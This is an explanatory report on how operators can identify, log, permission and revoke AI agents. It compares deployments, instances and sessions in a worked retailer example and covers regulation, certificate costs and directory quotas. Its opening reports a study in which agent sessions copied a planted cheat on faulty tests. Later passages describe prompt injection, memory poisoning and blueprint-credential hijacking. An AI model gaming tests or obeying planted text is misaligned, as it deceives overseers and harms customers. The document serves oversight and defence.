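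Vaid's results are good evidence that sessions of one model can diverge sharply, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary work. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. An operator whose model was that consistent would have less reason to separate sessions for this kind of fault, but would still need to know which customer's request led to a refund.

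### What the audit log records

An investigator can use a session identifier only if it reached the log. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues, the basis of AIMS, sets a minimum for audit events:

- the authenticated identifier of the agent
- the user or system for which the agent acted, if there was one
- the resource or tool
- the action requested and the authorization decision
- the time and a correlation identifier for the transaction or request
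- any security assessment or risk state that influenced the decision
- any revocation or other remedy, and its cause

No field is specifically for an instance or a session. If the retailer's agent identifier names the European deployment, it leaves 500 candidates for the copy that acted. The correlation identifier, a value that links log entries about the same piece of work, could reduce this to one. If the retailer keeps the same value throughout a session, it serves as a session identifier. If the software generates a new value for every request, the retailer will need its own log to connect each value to a session.

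The draft also requires operators to keep enough information to reconstruct an agent's behaviour afterwards. An operator that couldn't narrow down 500 candidates would have trouble meeting that requirement, even if it had filled in every field. But the draft leaves the retention period to the operator's security policy. If the retailer deleted its application log after a week and the payment service kept its own for a year, the correlation identifiers in payment entries more than a week old would no longer match anything in the retailer's log.

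Access tokens can also help show which copy acted. Kasselman and colleagues repeat existing advice that services should log a token's identifier or hash rather than the whole token. Suppose all the European copies share one agent identifier but each obtains its own tokens. The hash in the payment service's log would identify one copy, as long as the issuer had recorded which copy received the token. The retailer could narrow 500 candidates to 5 without creating instance identifiers.

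Existing logs can make even the coarser distinctions hard to see. Microsoft says Entra's audit logs don't distinguish agent identities from other types by default. An operation started by an agent identity appears under a service principal, the directory's usual record for an application, or under a user if the agent acts through its user account. An investigator therefore has to look up the logged object ID in the directory to find its type, or use a correlation ID to find the matching sign-in record.

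Microsoft's activity logs for Graph, the interface programs use to access its services, have the same limitation. They show an agent identity as an application and an agent's user account as a user. An investigator who searched these logs for "agents" could miss the relevant entries even though each contained the right ID. The retailer could avoid the problem by keeping its own list of agent IDs and marking their entries when it collects the logs.

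### What regulators ask for

The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems but does not specify which level of identifier they must use. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, with enough traceability for its purpose. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations that use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The Act comes closest to requiring session records for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the start and end of each use.

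These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus amendment moved them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Stand-alone high-risk systems include those used in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* explains that the delay allows the necessary standards and support to be put in place first. An agent that tracks parcels and makes refunds would probably not count as high-risk, but it probably would if the retailer adapted it to screen job applicants.

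The Act's registration duty works at a coarser level because it applies to AI systems, which are closest to agent classes. One entry could cover every copy of the job-screening agent, so it would help a regulator find the provider but not the session that rejected an applicant. The European Commission had proposed dropping registration for systems in the listed fields that their providers assess as not high-risk, but Parliament and the Council kept the duty and simplified what providers must submit (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

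The retailer's current agent is more likely to fall under the Act's transparency rules. The delay does not cover providers of systems that interact directly with people, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator. These providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system. Chan and colleagues point out that people may still not know which system it is. A customer could receive the required notice but have no identifier to quote in a complaint, unless the retailer chose to show one.

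The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has asked about granularity but has not chosen a level. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent's identity metadata should be fixed or last only as long as a task. They also asked whether identities should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way. Any of the four levels could answer the first two questions. A fixed identity would suit a class or deployment, while one that lasts for a task is closer to a session.

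The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) has published a summary of them and is still taking comments on a rolling basis. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI". NCCoE plans to produce a practice guide with example systems, which may need identifiers at a particular level to work. For now, an operator can't cite NIST as requiring identifiers for instances or sessions.

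Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives more definite advice in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It recommends that each agent have a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically. The identity should be tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department, and a central system should issue and track all identities. The operator should record whether the agent acted independently or for a particular person. For agents bought from another company, IMDA suggests asking for identity tokens for each agent and logs of its tool calls and access history.

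IMDA does not define whether two copies count as one agent. Its central catalogue is meant to keep agents from multiplying unnoticed and to help operators remove identities they no longer need, so it suits a few lasting deployments better than 144,000 sessions a day. But in its advice on deploying OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA asks operators to make all agent actions "logged and attributable". The retailer could list two agent identities in the catalogue and still need session labels in its logs to trace a particular refund to the copy that issued it.

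One of IMDA's case studies describes detailed records but no separate identity for each interaction. Dayos, an enterprise automation company, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. About 60% of these are low-risk, such as password resets, and the agent handles them without a human engineer. Every action produces a record of how the agent classified the request and how confident it was, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. If each record includes the ticket number, that number can serve as the session identifier.

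## What does it cost to identify every instance or session?

Identifying every session can involve four jobs: generating a string, signing a credential, creating a directory record, and storing the identifier in logs and searching for it. Their costs differ greatly, and an operator can do some of them without the others. A session label in the retailer's own log, for example, needs neither a signature nor a directory record.

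Generating an identifier takes almost no computation. A common choice is a UUID, a 128-bit number that any program can generate without a central authority. The IETF's *RFC 9562* puts the possible rate at 10 million or more per second per machine, so one machine could produce a year's worth of the retailer's session identifiers, about 52.6 million, in roughly five seconds. The usual random UUID has 122 random bits, so the chance that any two of those identifiers match is less than one in a billion billion.

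### How many credentials the issuer has to sign

A credential takes more work to issue and maintain than an identifier string because the issuer has to check what it is naming, sign the credential and replace it before it expires. Kasselman and colleagues recommend short-lived credentials for agents, partly because they reduce the need for revocation. A long-running instance may therefore need many of them.

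Suppose *N* units are running at any moment, each runs for a time *L*, and each credential lasts for a time *T*. In a steady state, *N*/*L* units start per unit of time. Each needs *L*/*T* credentials over its life, rounded up to a whole number, so the issuer's rate is:

(*N* / *L*) × ⌈*L* / *T*⌉

The brackets mean "round up". With hourly credentials, the retailer's 200 day-long instances need 24 each, or 4,800 signatures a day. Its sessions last only ten minutes, so each needs one, which makes 144,000 a day or 1.7 a second. The retailer has 720 times as many new sessions as new instances each day, but they need only 30 times as many credentials. (If lifetimes vary, the operator should round up for each unit before averaging, because a few long sessions will need renewals that the average hides.)

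In practice, issuers replace credentials early so that a short outage doesn't leave software with an expired one. SPIRE, the main open-source issuer for SPIFFE identifiers, replaces a certificate halfway through its life by default, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*. This doubles the number of signatures for instances to 9,600 a day, but makes no difference to ten-minute sessions with hourly certificates. It matters for sessions only when credentials are very short:

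| Credential lifetime | Instances, replaced at expiry | Instances, replaced at half-life | Sessions, replaced at expiry | Sessions, replaced at half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 200 a day | 400 a day | 144,000 a day | 144,000 a day |
| 1 hour | 4,800 a day | 9,600 a day | 144,000 a day | 144,000 a day |
| 5 minutes | 57,600 a day | 115,200 a day | 288,000 a day | 576,000 a day |

Shorter-lived credentials therefore narrow the difference in signatures between instances and sessions. With five-minute credentials, sessions need only five times as many signatures as instances, because there are five open sessions for every running instance.

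These counts depend on how many copies hold a credential, not on how many different names they use. If all 100 European copies shared the identifier `support/eu` but each had its own key and certificate, the issuer would sign as many certificates as if each copy had its own name. An operator that already gives every copy a certificate can therefore add instance identifiers without any extra signing.

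Google Cloud's *Increase certificate creation throughput using CA pools* has a simpler formula, which multiplies the number of running workloads by the renewal rate and adds the number of new workloads per second. In Google's example, 10,000 workloads renew every 12 hours and one new workload starts each second, which requires 1.23 certificates a second. New workloads account for most of that, even in a cluster that Google calls relatively stable. For the retailer's sessions, the formula gives 168,000 certificates a day instead of 144,000, because it counts renewals that ten-minute sessions don't need. The formula is reasonable for planning, but it overcounts when most units finish before their first renewal.

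### Bursts are harder than averages

Signing the retailer's average of 1.7 credentials a second is a very light load for an issuer. But if an outage ended all 1,000 open sessions and the customers came back within ten seconds, the retailer would need 100 credentials a second, about 60 times its average. An operator that started 10,000 agents within a minute would need 167 a second.

Runs of that size already happen. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. How OpenAI identified those agents is not public. If every agent had run for the full 88 hours and needed a new credential each hour, the run would have required about 880,000 credentials, or 2.8 a second on average, which is less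 than twice the retailer's rate for sessions. The difficulty would have come at the start, and possibly again at each renewal, because agents that receive credentials in the same minute will also need new ones in the same minute unless the software staggers them.

Zeng and Zhang explain in *From Adoption to Innovation* that before LinkedIn adopted SPIRE, traffic spikes easily overwhelmed its in-house issuer, which handled every certificate request directly. The issuer also couldn't provide short-lived certificates.

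### What issuers can handle

Signing is a small part of the work. Cloudflare's *Scaling and benchmarking* reports that each processor core of a rented four-core server made over 10,000 signatures a second with ECDSA, a widely used signature method, and about 200 with the older RSA. At those rates, one core could sign the retailer's 144,000 session credentials in about 15 seconds with ECDSA or 12 minutes with RSA. Cloudflare speeds up ECDSA by preparing some of the random values in advance.

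Issuing a complete certificate takes much longer. HashiCorp's *Understanding Vault performance* tested Vault, a product that stores secrets and issues certificates. A single client waited about 560 milliseconds for a certificate, and throughput stopped rising at around 25 simultaneous clients, which implies a maximum of about 45 certificates a second. The signature method made little difference, so something other than signing was probably the limit. The tests show that a working issuer can be much slower than its processor would allow, though HashiCorp ran them with audit logging on and warns that the results are not universal limits.

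Keyfactor's *Maximizing Performance* suggests that database writes can limit how fast certificates are issued. Keyfactor's issuer, EJBCA, can sign tens to hundreds of certificates a second as installed, and thousands on well-tuned infrastructure. Two of the changes that Keyfactor recommends give "a big boost", and each removes a database write. EJBCA is fastest in a mode that issues certificates without storing any record of them.

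Managed services also impose quotas. Google Cloud's *Quotas and limits* allows 7 certificates a second from each certificate authority in its Enterprise tier, 25 in its cheaper DevOps tier, and 100 across a project in one location. The retailer's average of 1.7 fits under all of these, but a burst of 167 exceeds even the project's quota unless Google agrees to raise it. The table shows how long each issuer would take to supply 10,000 credentials at its stated or estimated rate:

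| Issuer or operation | Credentials a second | Time for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA signature alone, one core | 10,000 | 1 second |
| SPIRE, default limit for one network address | 500 | 20 seconds |
| RSA signature alone, one core | 200 | 50 seconds |
| Google's service, default limit for one project and location | 100 | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| Vault, as HashiCorp tested it | about 45 | nearly 4 minutes |
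| Google's service, one DevOps-tier authority | 25 | 6 minutes 40 seconds |

A delay of a few minutes would be negligible in an 88-hour research run but a serious problem for customers waiting for a reply.

### SPIRE's limits

SPIRE has a central server that signs certificates and a helper program on each machine that fetches them for the software there. (SPIRE calls the helper an "agent", but it isn't an AI agent.) The limit of 500 signing requests a second, given in SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*, applies to each network address, and the operator can turn it off. A burst of 167 a second would be within the limit even if every request came from one address.

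Adding new machines could take longer than signing certificates. Each machine has to prove its identity before its helper can get certificates, and SPIRE allows one attempt per second from each IP address. If an operator added 500 machines behind a load balancer, and the server received only the load balancer's address, the machines would need more than eight minutes to join. The operator can avoid this delay by passing the machines' real addresses to the server.

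The best test of SPIRE under rapid renewal comes from *CRISP* (2024), which proposes a way to protect stored data from tampering. The experiment added a helper every 15 minutes, up to 25, and gave each one 9,000 certificates with lifetimes of 20 to 120 seconds. Renewing all 225,000 certificates halfway through their lifetimes would take at least 3,750 signatures a second, more than 2,000 times the retailer's average. Throughput on one ordinary server kept rising as helpers joined. A single server running in protected hardware could not keep up, but adding servers helped until there were ten. The test used a fixed set of identities, so its results apply more to renewals than to creating new sessions.

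New identities are harder to issue in SPIRE because each one needs a registration entry describing the software that may use it. The server reloads its entries every five seconds by default, and each helper checks for changes every five seconds, so a new session could wait up to about ten seconds for its identity. This delay matters little for an instance that runs all day, but a customer who has just opened a chat would probably notice it.

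SPIFFE's *Scaling SPIRE* says the database is usually the bottleneck, because the authorization checks at each five-second update are relatively resource-intensive. Its rough guide is two 16-core servers for 1,000 workloads on up to 1,000 machines, and four 16-core servers with more memory for 10,000 workloads on the same number of machines. If entries changed slowly, the smaller setup would fit the retailer's 1,000 open sessions and the larger one a run of 10,000 agents. But the retailer would create and remove 100 entries a minute, and SPIFFE lists frequent registration changes as a separate factor in sizing.

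The load also depends on how many machines keep a certificate for each identity. At Uber, which runs SPIRE on more than 250,000 machines, every machine in a group used to keep a certificate for every service registered to that group, whether or not the service was running there. The engineers changed the helper to keep only a limited number of recently used certificates. This reduced signing requests, lowered processor use by 40% and let Uber register about 2.5 times as many workloads in a group. If the retailer registered each session on all 20 machines where it might run, and every helper fetched the certificate in advance, the issuer would sign 2.9 million certificates a day instead of 144,000.

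LinkedIn runs five SPIRE servers in each cluster, which together support up to 50,000 machines. But Zeng and Zhang found that registration was too much overhead for short-lived workloads, which gain nothing from certificate renewal. For jobs such as automated software builds, LinkedIn skips the helper and the registration entry. The job sends a service beside the SPIRE server a token that proves the job's origin, and gets a certificate back directly. Agent sessions are more like these jobs than like long-running services, so an operator that wants a credential for every session should probably do something similar.

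The need to sign certificates quickly can also affect how well an operator protects its signing key. LinkedIn keeps its root key in a hardware security module, a device designed to prevent anyone from copying the keys inside it. But LinkedIn signs everyday certificates with a key in the server's memory, because signing in the hardware was too slow for its needs. An operator with only two deployments to certify would have less reason to keep a signing key in memory.

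### Directory records are the tighter limit

A directory record has to stay available to administrators, access rules and other services, and somebody eventually has to delete it. Entra reaches its limit on the number of these records well before it runs out of signing capacity.

Microsoft limits management platforms from other companies to 250 agent identities per blueprint when they use their own permissions. The limit does not apply to Microsoft's own platforms or to requests on behalf of a signed-in user. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) describes the limit more broadly, as 250 per blueprint in each tenant (one organisation's directory). The retailer's 200 instances would fit under one blueprint, but its 1,000 open sessions would need at least four. Blueprints are supposed to follow trust boundaries, and the retailer would be adding the extra ones only to get around a quota.

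Creating records in quick succession can also cause errors. If a program creates an agent identity and immediately tries to create its user account, Entra may return a "not found" error for the identity. The same can happen when a program creates a blueprint and then its principal, or the principal and then its first agent identity. Microsoft advises retrying after increasingly long waits, which helps explain the unpredictable delays it warns of for temporary identities.

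Deleting a record does not immediately make room for a new one. In Microsoft Entra, a user without administrator rights can create at most 250 objects. A deleted object counts fully toward that limit for the 30 days while it can be restored, then as a quarter of an object for another 30 days. Microsoft therefore advises users who reach the limit to delete their old applications permanently.

Deleted identities also appear to count against the quota for a whole tenant. *How to disable soft deletion for entra resource in tenant* (He, 2025) reports that managed identities (accounts that Azure provides for software) from Red Hat's tests still counted against its tenant quota for 30 days after they were deleted. *Managed Identities Faq* (2026), an AI-written summary of a change to Microsoft's documentation, gives the same rule and adds that Entra blocks new managed identities once a tenant reaches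 98% of its quota. Neither source covers agent identities, but agent identities probably follow the same rule, because Datadog Security Labs explains that they are a subtype of service principals, and Microsoft keeps deleted service principals for 30 days.

Hayden (2026) started a forum thread because a school could not add 100 new students to its full directory. A volunteer moderator replied that the default tenant quota was 50,000 objects, or 300,000 with a verified domain. Suppose the retailer created a directory identity for every session and deleted it ten minutes later. At 144,000 sessions a day, it would fill even the larger quota in about two days, and to continue it would need room for about 4.3 million deleted records. If it created identities for instances instead, at 200 a day, it would have about 6,200 records at any time, or 2% of the larger quota.

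The retailer could free the space by permanently deleting each record immediately, but this would make its logs harder to use. An investigator who looked up a logged object ID in the directory would find nothing and would need a copy of the record kept elsewhere. If an agent identity had a user account, deleting the identity also leaves that account in the directory, and an administrator has to remove it separately.

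Adding identities need not mean adding keys, since Entra's agent identities all rely on their blueprint's credential. Datadog Security Labs describes how the software uses that credential to get a token naming a specific agent identity, then exchanges it for a token that lets the software act as that identity. The retailer would need to make two requests for each new token, but Microsoft's servers would sign the tokens.

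### Storing an identifier is cheaper than searching for it

If every session writes 50 log events and each event includes the session's identifier as a standard 36-byte UUID string, the identifiers add 1.8 KB per session, which is probably less than the text of the session's conversation. At 144,000 sessions a day, this adds about 260 MB a day, or 95 GB a year.

Instance identifiers of the same length would take up the same space, because storage depends on the number of events. But the retailer has to search many more distinct values with sessions, about 52.6 million a year compared with 73,000 for instances. To find one value quickly, a log system normally builds an index, a separate structure that lists where each value occurs. The system has to update the index as events arrive, and an index of sessions gains 100 new values every minute.

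Indexes and searches also add load to certificate databases. Keyfactor says that removing unnecessary indexes can make its EJBCA certificate software about 10% faster. By default, EJBCA returns no more than 500 results for some searches and stops others after ten seconds, because a broad query could otherwise overload the database.

The retailer may not need an index of sessions for every investigation. If it knows that a disputed refund came from Europe within a particular hour, it only has to search the events from the 3,000 or so sessions that started in that hour. That is about 150,000 events, which a computer can read through without an index. An index is much more useful when a customer quotes a session identifier but nobody knows the date, because the search then covers 2.6 billion events for each year of logs. Including the date and deployment in the identifier would avoid most of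 this searching, but would also reveal both to anyone who saw it.

Session identifiers cause more trouble in systems that monitor measurements such as response times and error rates. Many of these systems store a separate series for each combination of labels, so a label with many possible values (a high-cardinality label) multiplies the number of series. If the retailer tracked ten measurements for each instance, it would create 2,000 new series a day. Tracking them for each session would create 1.44 million, most with only ten minutes of data. The retailer can avoid this by labelling measurements with the deployment or instance and keeping session identifiers in the logs. Instance labels would show where errors had risen, and the logs would show which of that instance's sessions were affected.

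### Which limits come from present products

Some of these limits could disappear without any change in how identifiers work. In July 2025, AWS raised the default limit on certificates issued by each private certificate authority from 1 million to 100 million for most configurations (AWS, 2025). At one certificate per session, the retailer would have reached the old limit in a week but would take nearly two years to reach the new one.

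Prices can also be a poor guide to the underlying cost. On the DevOps tier in Google Cloud's *Certificate Authority Service pricing*, the first 50,000 certificates in a month cost $0.30 each, the next 50,000 cost $0.03 each, and the rest cost $0.0009 each. With one authority and a 30-day month, hourly certificates for the retailer's instances would cost about $16,560 a month if it replaced them only at expiry. Certificates for every session would cost about $20,320 a month, or 23% more for 30 times as many certificates. Google also offers a subscription for customers who need more than a million. An operator that ran its own issuer would pay for servers and staff instead, and the extra signatures would add little to either.

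A directory need not be as slow as Entra's quotas might suggest. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype registry that checks who controls an agent's internet domain, ties the agent's name to its key and records the registration in a log that others can audit. Registration took 58 milliseconds on average and no more than 153 milliseconds in 99% of cases. The prototype handled more than 19,000 registrations a second without visibly slowing down, so it could register 10,000 agents in about half a second. But the paper leaves large-scale deployment to future work, and a short speed test can't show how a registry performs after years of accumulating 144,000 records a day.

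Some delay will remain with any central issuer, because the software must send a request and wait for the answer. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a new identity protocol for agents, calls the time needed to issue standard X.509 certificates "incompatible with ephemeral agent creation". That claim is too strong for the retailer's sessions, since even the 560 milliseconds that HashiCorp measured is less than 0.1% of a ten-minute conversation, and the agent could greet the customer while it waited. The claim is more convincing for a sub-agent that exists for two seconds. It would spend over a quarter of that time waiting unless its deployment could create the credential without contacting the central issuer.

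The operator also has to handle its largest burst, either with spare capacity or by making some agents wait. And it has to keep a record of what each identifier referred to. EJBCA's fastest mode avoids this by not storing the certificates it issues, but then nobody can search the issuer for them. If the retailer used that mode and put a random string in each certificate, it would need its own table linking each string to a session, and would have to keep the table for as long as somebody might dispute a refund.

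## At which level should permissions be granted and withdrawn?

An operator can log every session but write access rules for whole deployments. A log records past events, so it can contain identifiers that nobody knew in advance. An access rule has to exist before the agent's first request and keep working after the agent restarts, so it suits a principal that rarely changes. But when something goes wrong, the operator may want to stop a much smaller unit than the one it gave permissions to.

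### Why access rules name stable principals

If the rules of the retailer's order database named instances, the retailer would have to add 200 entries and remove 200 old ones every day, because it starts 200 instances a day. Each new instance would have to wait for its entry before it could read an order. Rules for sessions would need 100 new entries a minute. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* warns that a policy change might take a few minutes to work, which is a large part of a ten-minute conversation. Rules for deployments need only two entries, however many instances the retailer runs. These figures assume that the database compares whole identifiers and can't match just the stable part of a longer one.

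Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* describes creating a hosted resource with an identity but no code, setting its permissions, and adding the agent's code later as an update. Google calls this resource an "Agent Runtime instance", but it is closer to a deployment than to a running copy. Later versions of the agent can go into the same resource and keep its permissions.

Deleting the resource breaks this continuity, because the replacement gets a new principal. Google gives every agent identity basic access to models, logs and its own sessions, so the retailer's replacement could start up and greet customers. But it couldn't read an order until an administrator granted access to the new principal. If each agent had five grants, the weekly redeployments described earlier would leave 510 inactive grants in the rules after a year, and an auditor would have to separate them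 from the ten that still worked.

When a rule that denies access stops applying, the failure can be harder to notice than a missing permission because it may not cause an error. If the retailer had barred the old European agent from its payroll records by name, that rule would presumably not apply to the replacement. Google also lets operators write rules for all the agents in a project or organisation, which should survive a redeployment because they don't name a particular agent. Google suggests project-wide grants for common needs such as logging and model access, and individual grants for sensitive data.

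According to Microsoft, when an administrator deletes a blueprint, Entra also deletes the agent identities created from it and those identities' user accounts, and the administrator has 30 days to undo the deletion.

One disadvantage of a stable principal is that the agent can change while its permissions stay the same. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent approved to read a calendar and later given access to email, files or payments. The agent can now do much more, although nobody has deployed new code. The paper recommends a fresh approval or new limits whenever an operator adds a tool, changes a tool's definition or lets the agent delegate to sub-agents.

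### When separate principals help

Two agents need separate principals if one should have a permission that the other lacks. Suppose again that one in a hundred of the retailer's sessions makes a refund. With one principal per deployment, all 1,000 open sessions have permission to make refunds. If the retailer moved refunds to a separate agent with its own principal, only about ten open sessions would need that agent, and the other 990 would have no direct way to make a refund. A hijacked support session could still request a refund through the refund agent, so that agent would have to check each request against the order.

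Separate principals also help when departments run the same agent. Microsoft describes a company where several sales teams each deploy the same sales assistant. Each deployment has its own agent identity, so an administrator can give one team's agent extra permissions, or disable it, without affecting the others. All the identities come from one blueprint, so the administrator can also disable every assistant at once or withdraw one permission from all of them.

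Microsoft recommends putting the permissions all the agents need on the blueprint and giving each identity only the extra permissions its agent needs. This saves work but makes permissions harder to review. Datadog Security Labs points out that inherited permissions take effect when Entra issues a token and don't appear on the agent identities that inherit them. An administrator who looked only at one team's identity could underestimate what its agent can do.

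### Narrower rights for one session

A session can have fewer rights than its deployment without becoming a principal. AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* shows how, using an agent that serves both sales and finance employees. Each department should see only its own customer records:

1. An employee signs in, and the sign-in service puts the employee's department in a signed token.
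2. The agent sends this token to AWS and asks to use a role that all the employees share.
3. AWS checks the token and returns credentials that last 15 minutes and include the department as a tag.
4. When the agent queries the database, AWS compares the tag with the section of the table that the agent wants to read, and refuses a request for another department's section.

The agent's own role can't read the database at all, so planted text that makes the model ignore its instructions still can't give it access to the other department's records. AWS notes that the tag could contain something other than a department. If the retailer used a customer number, each session could read only one customer's orders. The database would need only one rule, allowing access to records whose customer number matches the tag.

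This protection depends on the service that holds the data. In the same example, the agent's code filters searches of company documents by department, because AWS's access rules can't check that filter. AWS suggests separate document collections for stricter isolation. For outside services such as Salesforce, the agent exchanges the employee's token for one the service accepts, and the service applies its own rules about what that employee may see. A customer who hasn't signed in has no token to exchange, so the retailer would need another way to limit anonymous sessions.

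A token can even be limited to a single transaction. Kasselman and colleagues describe transaction tokens, which a service obtains in exchange for an ordinary access token and passes among its internal components. For a €40 refund, the token could specify the transaction and the amount. A thief who found it in a log couldn't use it for a €400 refund or a different transaction. However, the token would not show whether the customer deserved the refund.

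*Authorization Architectures* calls this combination of a stable identity record and short-lived, narrow authority the strongest pattern, but says other designs may suit other deployments. Under this pattern, the retailer has two principals and puts the limits for each session in the tokens.

### Revoking access where the fault lies

Suppose a customer pastes text with hidden instructions into a European session, and the agent starts trying to look up other people's orders. The retailer could revoke the deployment, which would stop 500 open sessions, the instance, which would stop five, or the session itself. Other faults call for a different choice:

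| Fault | Unit to revoke | Open sessions stopped | When a replacement starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text in one conversation | Session | 1 | The new session doesn't contain the text |
| Out-of-date policy file on one copy | Instance | 5 | The new copy loads the current file |
| Wrong settings in Europe | Deployment | 500 | The fault returns until the retailer corrects the settings |
| Faulty instructions in both deployments | Agent class | 1,000 | The fault returns until the retailer corrects the instructions |

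Revoking the whole European deployment because of one hijacked session would cut off 499 other customers. Revoking the instance would cut off only four others, but the hijacked session might resume on another instance.

AWS allows an administrator to block one use of a role without affecting the rest. AWS calls each use a role session. The software that takes on the role names the session, and an access rule can deny requests made under that name. This works only if the names differ. The sample code in AWS's sales and finance example gives every employee's credentials the same name, "agent-user-session", so a rule against that name would block everybody. The retailer could avoid this by using its own session identifier as the name.

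Revoking copies one at a time doesn't work if the fault is in shared code or instructions. Even if the retailer ended all 1,000 open sessions at once, new ones with the same fault would start at 100 a minute and reach 1,000 again within ten minutes. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes how to reject all credentials issued before a chosen time instead. This disables stolen credentials and lets legitimate software get new ones. But a faulty agent can get new ones too, so the retailer would have to block the role itself until it had fixed the agent.

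Entra's closest equivalent to revoking a class is disabling a blueprint, which Microsoft says prevents all its agent identities from authenticating. But a blueprint doesn't always correspond to a single class. In Microsoft's retail example, three different agents share a blueprint, so disabling it because of one faulty agent would stop the other two as well. If the retailer had separate blueprints for Europe and the US, it would have to disable both to revoke a class that spans the two regions.

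An operator can also withdraw one permission and leave the identity active. If faulty instructions made the agent approve refunds too easily, the retailer could remove the refund permission from both deployments while it investigated. The 99% of sessions that don't involve a refund could continue.

Some faults don't belong to any of the four levels. *Authorization Architectures* lists memory poisoning as a reason for revocation, along with leaked credentials, a change of model and the completion of a task. If a hijacked session saves planted text in shared memory, later sessions on any instance may read it. The retailer would have to remove the planted text as well as revoke the session.

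### What keeps working after revocation

Microsoft describes disabling a blueprint as a kill switch that "instantly blocks" its agent identities. According to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*, this blocks authentication and the issue of new tokens. Tokens that Entra has already issued may keep working. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) explains that a service normally validates such a token itself, without contacting Entra. Access can then last until the token expires after 60 or 90 minutes, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026), so disabling the blueprint may not stop a ten-minute session.

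Microsoft has a faster mechanism, continuous access evaluation, which can end access when an administrator disables or deletes an application's identity. For software identities, it covers only requests to Microsoft Graph, and developers have to opt in, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*. It would not protect the retailer's own order database. AWS checks current permissions every time software uses temporary credentials, so a change also affects credentials it issued earlier. Outside services that validate tokens themselves would need to receive a revocation signal and act on it.

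Revoking a token also doesn't necessarily stop the work it started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may have used the token to obtain another token or start a lasting job. For example, if the hijacked session had queued a refund for the payment service to process overnight, the refund could still go through after the session lost access. The paper proposes tracking everything that follows from the original grant of authority, and treating any job or token that the revocation doesn't cover as still open. The retailer would need to find the refund and cancel it separately.

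Permissions are harder to withdraw when agents delegate them to other agents. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes revocation as largely unsolved, because there is no clear way to propagate it immediately through a chain of tokens that agents have passed on and services check offline.

### When several identities share a key

Separate identifiers don't contain a breach if one credential gives access to all of them, as an Entra blueprint's can. Datadog Security Labs found that an attacker who can add a credential to a blueprint can gain access to every agent identity created from it, even in other organisations' directories. If the retailer gave its 200 instances separate identities under one blueprint, the attacker could use all of them, and could still use the other 199 after the retailer disabled the one that appeared in the logs.

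Using another organisation's blueprint can expose a company to risk from that supplier, because the supplier controls the credential and the company can neither see nor replace it. Datadog Security Labs compares giving permissions to such an agent to giving them to the supplier, and recommends creating a local version of the blueprint where possible.

An advantage of keeping credentials in one place is that nobody can take over an agent identity by adding a credential directly to it, so a security team can concentrate on who can change the blueprints. Microsoft recommends separate blueprints or credentials for development, testing and production, so that a breach in one environment doesn't spread to the others.

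Sessions that run on separate machines can still share the same permissions. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* warns that any code inside a session's virtual machine can read the credentials of the agent's role. An attacker who ran code in one customer's session would therefore have the permissions that the role gives every session. The sales and finance design limits the damage by keeping the database permissions out of the agent's own role.

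The retailer's instances have a similar weakness because each one runs five sessions. Even if every session had its own key, an attacker who took control of the process could read all five keys, and the retailer should then revoke the whole instance. Planted text alone should not expose the keys if the software keeps them away from the model, as Kasselman and colleagues require. In that case, revoking only the affected session may be enough.

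Google's certificate-bound tokens are less useful to a thief, because Google's services by default reject any sent from outside the agent's runtime. If requests pass through Google's agent gateway, the connection that proves possession of the certificate ends at the gateway. Google Cloud's *Context-Aware Access agent security* says Google therefore checks two further cryptographic proofs, which must come from the same private key.

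This protection is incomplete. According to Google Cloud's *Authenticate your AI agents*, calls between agents on Cloud Run, one of Google's hosting services, use unbound tokens by default. Operators can also turn the protection off so that agents can share tokens, though Google strongly discourages it. An attacker who controls the runtime could presumably use the token and certificate together there.

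### How long a stolen credential stays useful

A credential that expires soon needs revoking less often. Let's Encrypt now offers website certificates that last only 160 hours. McPherrin (2026) explains in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* that revocation is unreliable, so many services remain vulnerable until a stolen certificate expires, which can take 90 days. The shorter lifetime reduces the longest exposure by a factor of 13.5.

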